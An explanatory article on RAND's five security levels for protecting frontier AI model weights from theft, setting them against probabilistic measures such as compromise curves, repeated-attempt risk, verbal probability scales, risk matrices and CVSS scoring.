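# Security levels versus probabilistic measures of protection for frontier AI

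## Security levels for AI model weights and how they are defined

A frontier AI security level is a rating from 1 to 5 that indicates the most capable attackers a system can probably stop from stealing an AI model's weights. Policymakers, security staff and journalists use these ratings to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Critics would rather measure what an attack costs, how long it takes, how often it succeeds, or how probable it is within a stated period.

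A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain everything the model has learned. In the largest models they run to terabytes. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and nobody can take a copied file back. RAND also focused on weights because defenders have a fair chance of protecting them. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but terabytes of weights are hard to carry off unnoticed. The scale does not cover sabotage of a model or misuse of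 it through its ordinary interface.

### Five kinds of attacking operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the scale, starts by sorting attacks into five operational capacity (OC) categories, based on the people, time and money behind them and on what the attackers already have.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
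|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access |
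| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

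The categories classify operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. A skilled gang that attacks random targets counts as OC1. The budget covers money for the specific operation and excludes tools and access the attacker already has. This is one reason RAND warns against inferring how difficult an attack is for an attacker from its market price.

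OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher with a valid login and ten professional criminals on another continent. The defences against the two overlap only in part, but Nevo and colleagues put them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. They also describe the categories as thresholds along a continuum, with each category including the capacities of those below it. An operation with a $3 million budget therefore lies between two thresholds, and the user of the scale has to decide which category fits better.

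### What each level promises

Each security level (SL) corresponds to the category with the same number. The table gives Nevo and colleagues' key wording for each level and a few of the measures they first call for at that level.

| Level | A system that … | Measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" of moderate effort or without a specific target | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory external reviews |
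| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Interfaces that hinder copying of the weights; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

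The definitions of SL1 through SL4 say that a system "can likely thwart" certain operations, which in ordinary English means that the defender will probably succeed. SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them, meaning that a reasonable person might make that claim. A system could meet this definition even if most experts thought the attacker would win. Nevo and colleagues drop the hedge at one point in their running text, where they describe SL5 simply as a system "protected from" such operations. None of the five definitions specifies a percentage, a period of time, or a number of attempts.

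The middle column defines each level by its outcome, while the right-hand column lists measures from what Nevo and colleagues call a benchmark, an estimate of the minimum that a system with that outcome would need. An organisation could adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to a criminal syndicate, or hold the syndicate off with a different set of measures. Nevo and colleagues offer the benchmarks as rough calibration, to give companies and policymakers a common language, and say that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. But a claim that a company "is at SL3" may refer to either the outcome or the benchmark measures, and these call for quite different evidence.

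### From expert opinion to levels

To define the security levels, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. They included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts vouched for secret cases of its use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

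The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of a number. The published scores are therefore what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rather than arithmetic averages, and were refined over several rounds of feedback and in workshops.

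A measure that blocks a given attack vector is first included at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, meaning they have an estimated chance of more than one in five of succeeding with it. Five rows of the table illustrate this rule.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence enters at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
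| Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the vendor (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

If one applies the rule to all 38 vectors, ten call for a defence starting at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and only one, military takeover, at SL5. Yet the SL5 benchmark includes many other measures, such as an isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, and hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, so the rule alone cannot have produced it. This is partly because the rule sets only the level at which a defence begins, and stronger attackers call for stronger versions of the same defence. The rest of the benchmark came from further consultation. Nevo and colleagues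 describe the benchmarks as informed by the scores and then adjusted for interactions between measures, the need for redundancy, and other points the experts raised.

The experts consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 to be out of reach in 2024.

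### What the scores measure

The 20-point bands are not the probabilities behind the levels, because of the conditions under which the experts gave them. The victim is always an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus the defence that a vector is meant to overcome, where there is one. The attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker any real step closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The attacker is the member of the category best suited to that vector and makes a single attempt; more attempts would raise the chance that one succeeds.

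OC4 attackers score 5 for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access. This means that a single state operation using it against an ordinary company has a better than 80 percent chance of making useful progress. The chance of stealing the company's weights is lower, since partial success counts towards the score, and the chance of stealing them from a laboratory with SL4 defences is lower still. The scores also apply to ordinary companies, while the higher security levels concern well-defended systems. For those systems there are no numbers, only the word "likely" and the judgement of the people consulted.

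### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale determines what arithmetic can be done with the digits in SL1 to SL5. An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, second place shows that a runner finished behind the winner, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale has both equal steps and a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. For example, $20 is twice $10.

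Security levels are ordinal. SL4 is more secure than SL2, but not twice as secure, and the step from SL2 to SL3 may not be the same size as the step from SL3 to SL4. The attackers' budgets, which are on a ratio scale, suggest that the steps are unequal. The maximum budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

The feasibility scores divide probability, which is measured on a ratio scale, into five bands of equal width, so they carry more information than a ranking. But an attack that scores 4 may be anywhere from one and a half to four times as likely to succeed as one that scores 2, depending on where each falls within its band. Probabilities in the bottom band can differ by a much larger factor, since a one-in-six chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1.

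### The levels in use in 2026

RAND has since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, which can leak in a casual conversation as well as through a network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five attacker categories and the original definitions, renames the existing levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), and adds insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer can have a different rating for each, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks its weights are the more likely target.

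The new work drew on 20 experts and 44 attack vectors, and used a different scoring method. The experts judged feasibility on a binary scale, and the researchers aggregated the answers and converted them into scores from 1 to 5. These scores seem to reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible, which is different from a band of success probability, although both use a scale of 1 to 5.

Others have begun to turn SL5 into a security standard for AI data centres. The standard's first revision, from May 2026, covers work that takes years to arrange, such as construction and buying hardware, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. It defines an SL5 system as one that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations, which is slightly stronger than RAND's definition of a system that could plausibly be claimed to do so.

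On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3 (SL-3). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Anthropic disputed the characterisation of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (also quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

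"Just below level 3" is ambiguous because the security levels are ordinal, with no defined distances between them. It could mean that a company has adopted most of the SL3 benchmark but lacks a few measures, or that its chance of stopping an OC3 operation falls slightly short of "likely". It could also mean that the company can stop criminal gangs but not its own staff, since SL3 requires both. Some evidence supports this last reading for Anthropic. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use chains of new zero-days, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The press accounts mostly describe level 3 as protection against cybercriminals and other non-state groups, and don't mention insiders.

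## The objection that levels flatten a probability

Someone who learns that a company is "just below level 3" still doesn't know how likely a criminal gang is to steal its weights. Critics of the security levels think this probability is what matters, and that it changes with the attacker's budget, time and number of attempts.

### The compromise curve

A system's compromise curve plots the probability that an attacker steals the weights within a set period, such as a year, against the attacker's budget. The curve never slopes down, since an attacker with $10 million can always run the $1 million operation. Where the curve is steeper, extra money improves the attacker's chances more.

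A compromise curve assumes that somebody attacks, so estimating the overall risk also requires a guess at how many attackers will try. RAND's feasibility scores do not quite make this assumption, because the experts had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether the flaw existed and the attacker could exploit it.

Computer scientists draw similar graphs from attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses a variant that also includes accidental failures. In one small example, a system goes down if either of its two components is disabled. Each component has a 50% chance of failing by accident, and the attacker can disable it only if it has failed and they spend 10 units attacking it. If the attacker must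 commit before seeing what has failed, spending 10 gives a 50% chance of success and spending 20 gives 75%. If the attacker can look first, spending 10 gives 75%, because they can use it on a component that has failed. The same system therefore has two curves, depending on whether the attacker can see the failures before choosing. The paper takes the costs and probabilities as given, and finding them for a real AI company is much harder.

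A security level is a claim about one point on the curve. Write P(b) for the probability of compromise at budget b, and t for the chance of holding out that counts as "likely". If budget stands in for everything else about the attacker, then:

- SL3 means that P($1 million) is below 1 − t.
- SL4 means that P($10 million) is below 1 − t.

RAND gives no value for t. Its standard for SL5 is even weaker than "likely", but *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes SL5 without qualification as security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". Read literally, that description puts t close to 100%.

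### The premises

The objection rests on four premises:

1. Protection is a matter of degree.
2. Attackers' means vary continuously.
3. A level discards the height and slope of the compromise curve.
4. Some decisions need the height or the slope.

A level is therefore not enough for those decisions, though it may be enough for others.

Hardly anyone denies that protection is a matter of degree. A defender has to decide what to do without knowing whether a particular attacker can find a hole in the system, and some systems are more likely to withstand an attack than others. One could object that the system either has such a hole or doesn't, so the probability only measures the defender's ignorance. This is partly right, and it affects what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly.

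RAND and its critics also agree that attackers' means vary continuously, since RAND describes its own categories that way. But this premise also weakens the critics' proposal, because attackers differ in expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access as well as money. RAND deliberately simplified all of these into a single scale, and a compromise curve simplifies further by keeping only the budget. A researcher with a valid login and $1,000 may have better odds than a gang with $1 million, and a single curve can't represent both. A critic who wants to replace SL3 with a curve needs at least two, one for outsiders and one for insiders.

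Levels do discard most of the curve, so very different systems can have the same level. If t is 80% and a company reports the highest level it meets, "SL3" means only that an OC3 operation has less than a 20% chance of success and an OC4 operation has a chance of 20% or more.

The clearest case of a decision this affects is a company choosing how much security to buy. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, points out that a company that sharply tightens its security on its own will slow down its research and its products. For example, restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. A manager weighing this slowdown would want to know how much risk the restriction removes. Suppose it cuts a criminal syndicate's chance of success from 15% to 1%. With t at 80%, the system was SL3 before and may well still be SL3 afterwards, in which case its level doesn't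 reflect the improvement.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier research for giving a single value for the cost of an attack. In one of its examples, the cheapest way to rob a bank account is through a cash machine, which costs the attacker 90 units. If the defender spends 30 on covering the keypad, the attacker's cheapest option becomes online banking, at 150. The earlier method counted only attacks that the defender could not prevent at any price, as if the defender had unlimited money, so its result doesn't help a defender decide whether to spend the 30.

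Other decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a company's security is good enough for it to train a more dangerous model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls the levels "security thresholds", and a threshold suits such decisions as long as everyone knows where it is.

### Two systems and one missing number

Here is an invented example. An attacker with $1 million has a 1% chance of breaching system A, and an attacker with $10 million has a 60% chance. For system B, the chances are 15% and 25%. The level of each system depends on what "likely" means:

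| "Likely" means a chance of holding out … | So the attacker's chance must be … | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 55% | below 45% | SL3 | SL4 |
| above 80% | below 20% | SL3 | SL3 |
| above 90% | below 10% | SL3 | SL2 at most |

RAND never gave the number that determines whether System B ranks above, level with or below System A. Two careful people could therefore apply the same definitions to the same facts and rank the systems in opposite orders. This is worse than a loss of detail, because an ordinal scale is supposed to get the order right.

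In the middle row, which system is better depends on who attacks. Both are SL3, but a criminal syndicate is fifteen times as likely to breach B as A, while a state operation is more than twice as likely to breach A as B. Suppose a share s of the attacks are OC4 operations and the rest are OC3, and that a stolen copy does the same harm whoever takes it. Then the average attack succeeds with probability 1 + 59s percent on A and 15 + 10s percent on B. These are equal when s is 2/7, or about 29%. A company should prefer A if it expects a smaller share of state operations than this, and B if it expects a larger one. It can't work out which system to prefer from the levels, even if it knows t.

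### Repeated attempts

So far each attacker has made a single attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent of each other, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 2% and n at 100, this comes to 87%. A system that stops 98 out of 100 state operations on average would count as SL4 on any ordinary reading of "likely", but its weights would probably still be stolen over 100 such operations. The most capable states can each run that many OC4 operations in a year, although they have many other targets.

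A system that only just meets SL4, with t at 80%, does much worse. Three independent operations have a 49% chance of getting the weights at least once, and ten have an 89% chance. To keep the total risk from 100 operations below 20%, the defender would have to keep each one's chance of success to about 0.2%, or 1 in 450.

RAND warns about repeated attempts when it gives its feasibility scores, but not when it defines the levels. The definitions also add to the problem, because an SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations", and even 51 out of 100 counts as "most". Nobody can take back a copied file, so thwarting most operations does little good if another one succeeds.

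The formula's result depends heavily on attempts being independent, and real attempts are not. RAND notes that states build up tools and use them repeatedly, including flaws in widely used software that work against many targets. In an extreme case, there is a 2% chance that a state already holds an exploit that works on the system, and attempts succeed only if it does. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, as before, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is also 2%. If about half of the 2% comes from a shared exploit and half from independent luck, the chance of at least one success is 64%.

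Correlation can also raise the attacker's chances above 87%, if the attacker learns from each failure or deliberately tries a different route each time. But a defender who catches an attempt can close the hole, and attackers have a reason to hold back because, as RAND points out, using a valuable exploit risks exposing it and losing it for other operations. So 87% is neither a maximum nor a minimum. Still, the range from 2% to 87% is a good reason to ask how many attempts a stated probability of compromise covers.

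### An attempt to put a number on SL5

One way to avoid the problem is to give the probability for a whole period, however many attempts the attacker makes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in the LessWrong comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*. Greenblatt had written that companies would need "state proof security (SL5)" once AI made AI research ten times faster. A commenter, jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that fully state-proof security doesn't exist and asked which SL5 Greenblatt meant.

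Greenblatt then explained that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights should be 80–90% likely to fail within two years, and that RAND's SL5 roughly corresponds to this. This is more demanding than RAND's definition. If the risk is the same in both years, an 80% chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a yearly risk of 1 − √0.8, or about 11%, and a 90% chance means about 5%. At those rates, the chance of losing the weights within five years is between 23% and 43%. The constant rate is a simplification, since an OC5 operation can take years and much of the risk may come late.

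jbash answered: "You're not going to get 80 percent two-year protection against that, period." RAND's measures would not achieve it, jbash thought, and had left out a number of standard spy techniques. No company would adopt the measures anyway, because the requirements for isolation and supply chains were too severe.

Part of this was a misunderstanding about the attacker. jbash had taken "top priority" to mean one of the three highest priorities of the Chinese state, on a par with its own survival. Greenblatt meant one of the year's three highest-priority cyber attacks, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5. jbash accepted that this was a weaker attacker, but still didn't think it reasonable to expect to protect a file in use against it for two years.

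By the end, the two disagreed about whether a defender can have an 80% chance of keeping the weights from an OC5 operation for two years. It would be hard to have such a specific argument about "state-proof" or "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The percentage helped make the disagreement clearer, but RAND's description of the attacker cleared up the misunderstanding. Neither of the two gave evidence for or against 80%, so the number did not help settle the disagreement.

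### How people read "likely"

Greenblatt wrote "likely" next to "80–90%". US intelligence analysts would have to call that "very likely". ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, fixes a range for each of seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
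| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under this standard, a system that "can likely thwart" an attack has a 20–45% chance of failing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for any probability above 66%, which would allow a chance of failure of up to 34%.

Intelligence agencies faced this problem early. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an old CIA survey by Wark, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, partly because the White House was unhappy with the quality of the intelligence it received.

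In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether readers understand the terms in ICD 203 as intended. They showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. For example, someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53%. People who saw only the words scored 32% on average. Adding a link to the official table raised this to only 39%, since fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. People who saw the numbers in brackets right after the words scored 66%.

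"Likely" was one of the better understood terms. People's best guesses averaged 73%, within the official range, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Even so, system B is SL4 for someone who reads "likely" as 73% and SL3 for someone who reads it as 77%. Security professionals might agree more closely than the general public does, but training doesn't guarantee it. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn fixed meanings for such phrases, varied just as much once the context changed.

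People don't even agree on how to rank some phrases by probability. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski collected answers from more than 5,000 people in an online quiz and found an almost even split on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. Interpretations varied most for "realistic possibility", which British intelligence officially defines as 40–50%.

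A company could easily adopt the fix that worked best in the experiment by writing "likely (more than 80%, for one OC3 operation)" wherever it now writes "likely". But it may not have any basis for the 80%.

### Two kinds of false precision

Each side in this debate accuses the other of false precision, but they mean different things by it. Critics of levels object that a single digit looks like a measurement. The line between SL3 and SL4 is sharp, but the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what SL4 requires, and nobody has said what probability the line represents. Systems with a 19% and a 21% chance of having their weights stolen may get different ratings, while systems at 1% and 19% get the same one.

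The objection to numbers is that "87%" looks like the result of a calculation. Here it was, but the 2% used in that calculation was made up. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers next to its verbal forecasts between 2004 and 2011. The unit's members resisted at first, partly because readers might think the numbers were scientific measurements. They got used to the practice, and the head of the experiment reported that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgements and made their uncertainty clearer.

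A company that uses a vague level needs to state its threshold, so that people know what it is claiming, while one that gives an unsupported number needs to add a range and explain where the number came from. ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, and forbids analysts from putting both in the same sentence. Following this rule, a security team could say that theft within a year is unlikely (20–45%), then add in a separate sentence that it has low confidence because no one has tested the system against a state attacker. Even when experts get a number badly wrong, stating it at least gives others something to check.

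People's probability estimates are usually coarse already. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in a five. This suggests that a few bands with stated boundaries would lose little of what an expert knows, at least in the middle of the scale. Bands would work less well for small probabilities, where the difference between 0.2% and 2% determines whether a system is likely to survive 100 independent attempts.

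RAND replies to the charge that its lines are too sharp by saying that the attacker categories only mark points on a continuum, and that readers should adapt their defences where the operation they are worried about differs from the definition. This is a fair answer for the horizontal axis of the compromise curve, because using a continuous scale in practice requires marking some points on it, and RAND specifies its points ($1 million, $10 million and so on). But a level also needs a point on the vertical axis, which RAND specifies only as "likely".

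## Errors caused by ordinal scores and risk matrices

Security teams give ordinal scores to individual threats as well as to whole systems. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a risk register, a list of the threats an organisation faces and its plan for each. To decide which threats to deal with first, many organisations place them in a risk matrix, a table with likelihood or frequency on one axis and severity on the other. The matrix's designer rates each cell in advance, often with a traffic-light colour. A team might judge phishing emails frequent but minor and theft of the model weights rare but catastrophic, look up the two cells, and spend its money on the threat with the higher rating.

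This matrix comes from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard that Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses as an example:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Marginal | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
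| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox mathematically compared the ratings in risk matrices with what they are meant to represent, the average harm over a period (frequency multiplied by severity).

Risk matrices have poor resolution. Two hazards in the same cell get the same rating, and which of two hazards in different cells is riskier often depends on where each lies within its cell. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

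A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order, leading anyone who follows it to fix the lesser hazard first. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent". The first rates medium because an ounce is negligible, and the second rates high because ten pounds is at least marginal. But the first machine leaks 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

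Such reversals are most common when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse hazards happen less often. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's simplest case, a matrix with only four cells. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A hazard rates low if it is below 0.5 on both axes, high if it is above 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. Now let frequency equal 0.75 minus severity:

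| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every hazard on this line that is rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low. If hazards are spread evenly along the line, and a team compares two at random and tosses a coin when their ratings match, it will pick the riskier one only 28% of the time, compared with 50% if it always tossed a coin. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks.

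The example is artificial, but negative correlation is common. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, people work hardest to prevent the most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. In computer security, too, companies face nuisance attacks every day but rarely suffer major thefts.

Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, yet the infections with higher ratings also had higher calculated risks. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added invented data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The real data were a weak test because so few of the infections were rated above low. Still, the result suggests that the theoretical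 worst case may not be typical.

Better colouring helps, but only up to a point. Cox proposed three requirements for a matrix:

- Every hazard in the lowest class should be less risky than every hazard in the highest.
- A small change in the inputs should never move a hazard straight from the lowest class to the highest.
- Cells of the same colour should represent roughly the same risk.

Krisper reports that, with evenly divided axes and three colours, three-by-three and four-by-four matrices each have only one colouring that meets these requirements, and five-by-five matrices have only two. In the four-by-four version, any hazard in the bottom quarter of either axis rates low. A hazard with a likelihood of 24% and a severity of 99% therefore rates low, with a risk of 0.24, while one with 26% on both axes rates medium, with a risk of only 0.07. The requirements ensure that high-rated hazards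 have a greater risk than low-rated ones, but they don't ensure that medium-rated hazards do.

### Range compression and arithmetic on ranks

Range compression means giving very different quantities the same score. It caused the mistake about the fuel leaks, since "frequent" covered both five times an hour and once a week. In the blood data, the infections rated low had risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. Centring bias, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, can make the compression worse, for example by reducing a five-point scale to three points.

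Near a boundary between ranks, by contrast, a tiny difference can change the score. In the car industry's safety standard, engineers rank how often drivers meet a hazardous situation, how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could control it. The sum of the ranks determines a safety class from A to D. According to Krisper, lowering one borderline rank can move a product from D to C and halve the development effort. The boundary between two of the exposure ranks is also unclear, because one means "a few times a year" and the next means "once a month or more often", which leaves six times a year unassigned.

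Many teams then multiply the ranks. As Krisper points out, nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying 3 by 2 seems reasonable, even though the digits are only labels for the words. The result can depend on something as arbitrary as which end of the scale gets the 1. Suppose hazard A has the highest of five frequencies and the lowest of five severities, while hazard B is third for frequency and second-lowest for severity:

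| Numbering | Hazard A | Hazard B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is worst, so the highest product comes first | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | B |
| 1 is worst, so the lowest product comes first | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | A |

The hazards are the same in both rows. The same problem occurs in the oil industry, where Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied the use of risk matrices in 2013. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes Bratvold's drilling example, in which reversing the scale swapped the priority of "severe losses" and "blowout prevention". According to a summary in the petroleum journal JPT, the three researchers drew on 30 papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use.

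Adding ranks can work if the steps are regular. Suppose each step up in frequency means ten times as often, and each step up in severity means ten times as much harm. The ranks then act as exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities, so the sums put hazards in the right order, apart from errors due to rounding within each step. A hazard with ranks 1 and 5 has about the same risk as one with ranks 3 and 3, and both sum to 6. Multiplying the ranks would wrongly score them 5 and 9. A purely ordinal scale doesn't specify the distance between ranks, so even adding them isn't valid.

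### How CVSS turns words into a decimal

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams often use it to decide which to fix first. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones, who created a rival method of measuring risk, notes that CVSS has experts rate each new flaw on a list of characteristics. He objects only to multiplying ordinal ratings, not to using them.

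CVSS version 3.1 assigns a number to each of the expert's verbal judgements. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, it then calculates:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data change) and availability (the system stops working). The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

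A server that holds model weights might have two flaws. One lets anyone on the network read everything on it. The other gives full control of the server, but only to someone who already has a local account.

| Judgement | Remote reading | Local takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Network: 0.85 | Local: 0.55 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None: 0.85 | Low: 0.62 |
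| Help needed from another user | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High: 0.56 | High: 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None: 0 | High: 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | None: 0 | High: 0.56 |
| **Base score** | **7.5** | **7.8** |

For a company trying to keep weights secret, the remote flaw is clearly worse because it exposes the weights to far more people. It gets the lower score because the formula counts confidentiality, integrity and availability equally. CVSS has optional settings to correct for this. If the company marks confidentiality as highly important, the remote flaw scores 9.3 and the other scores 7.8. But the score usually reported for a flaw is the base score, which doesn't reflect what a particular company needs to protect.

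Small disagreements between raters can also change a score substantially. In CVSS, a flaw that gives full control of a server to anyone on the network scores 9.8 ("critical") if the rater considers the attack's complexity low, and 8.1 ("high") if the rater considers it high. That single judgment changes the score by 1.7, even though CVSS reports scores to one decimal place, which suggests that it can distinguish 8.1 from 8.2. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, similarly warns that the use of risk matrices is "very subjective" and that raters tend to vary significantly.

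The base score also isn't a probability of attack. None of its inputs records whether anyone has written code to exploit the flaw or is using it against real targets. Two flaws can both score 9.8 even if criminals use one every day and ignore the other. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability of exploitation. Version 4.0 of CVSS, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaws. This avoids multiplying the ranks directly, but the base score still leaves out actual exploitation.

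### Experiments on how people read matrices

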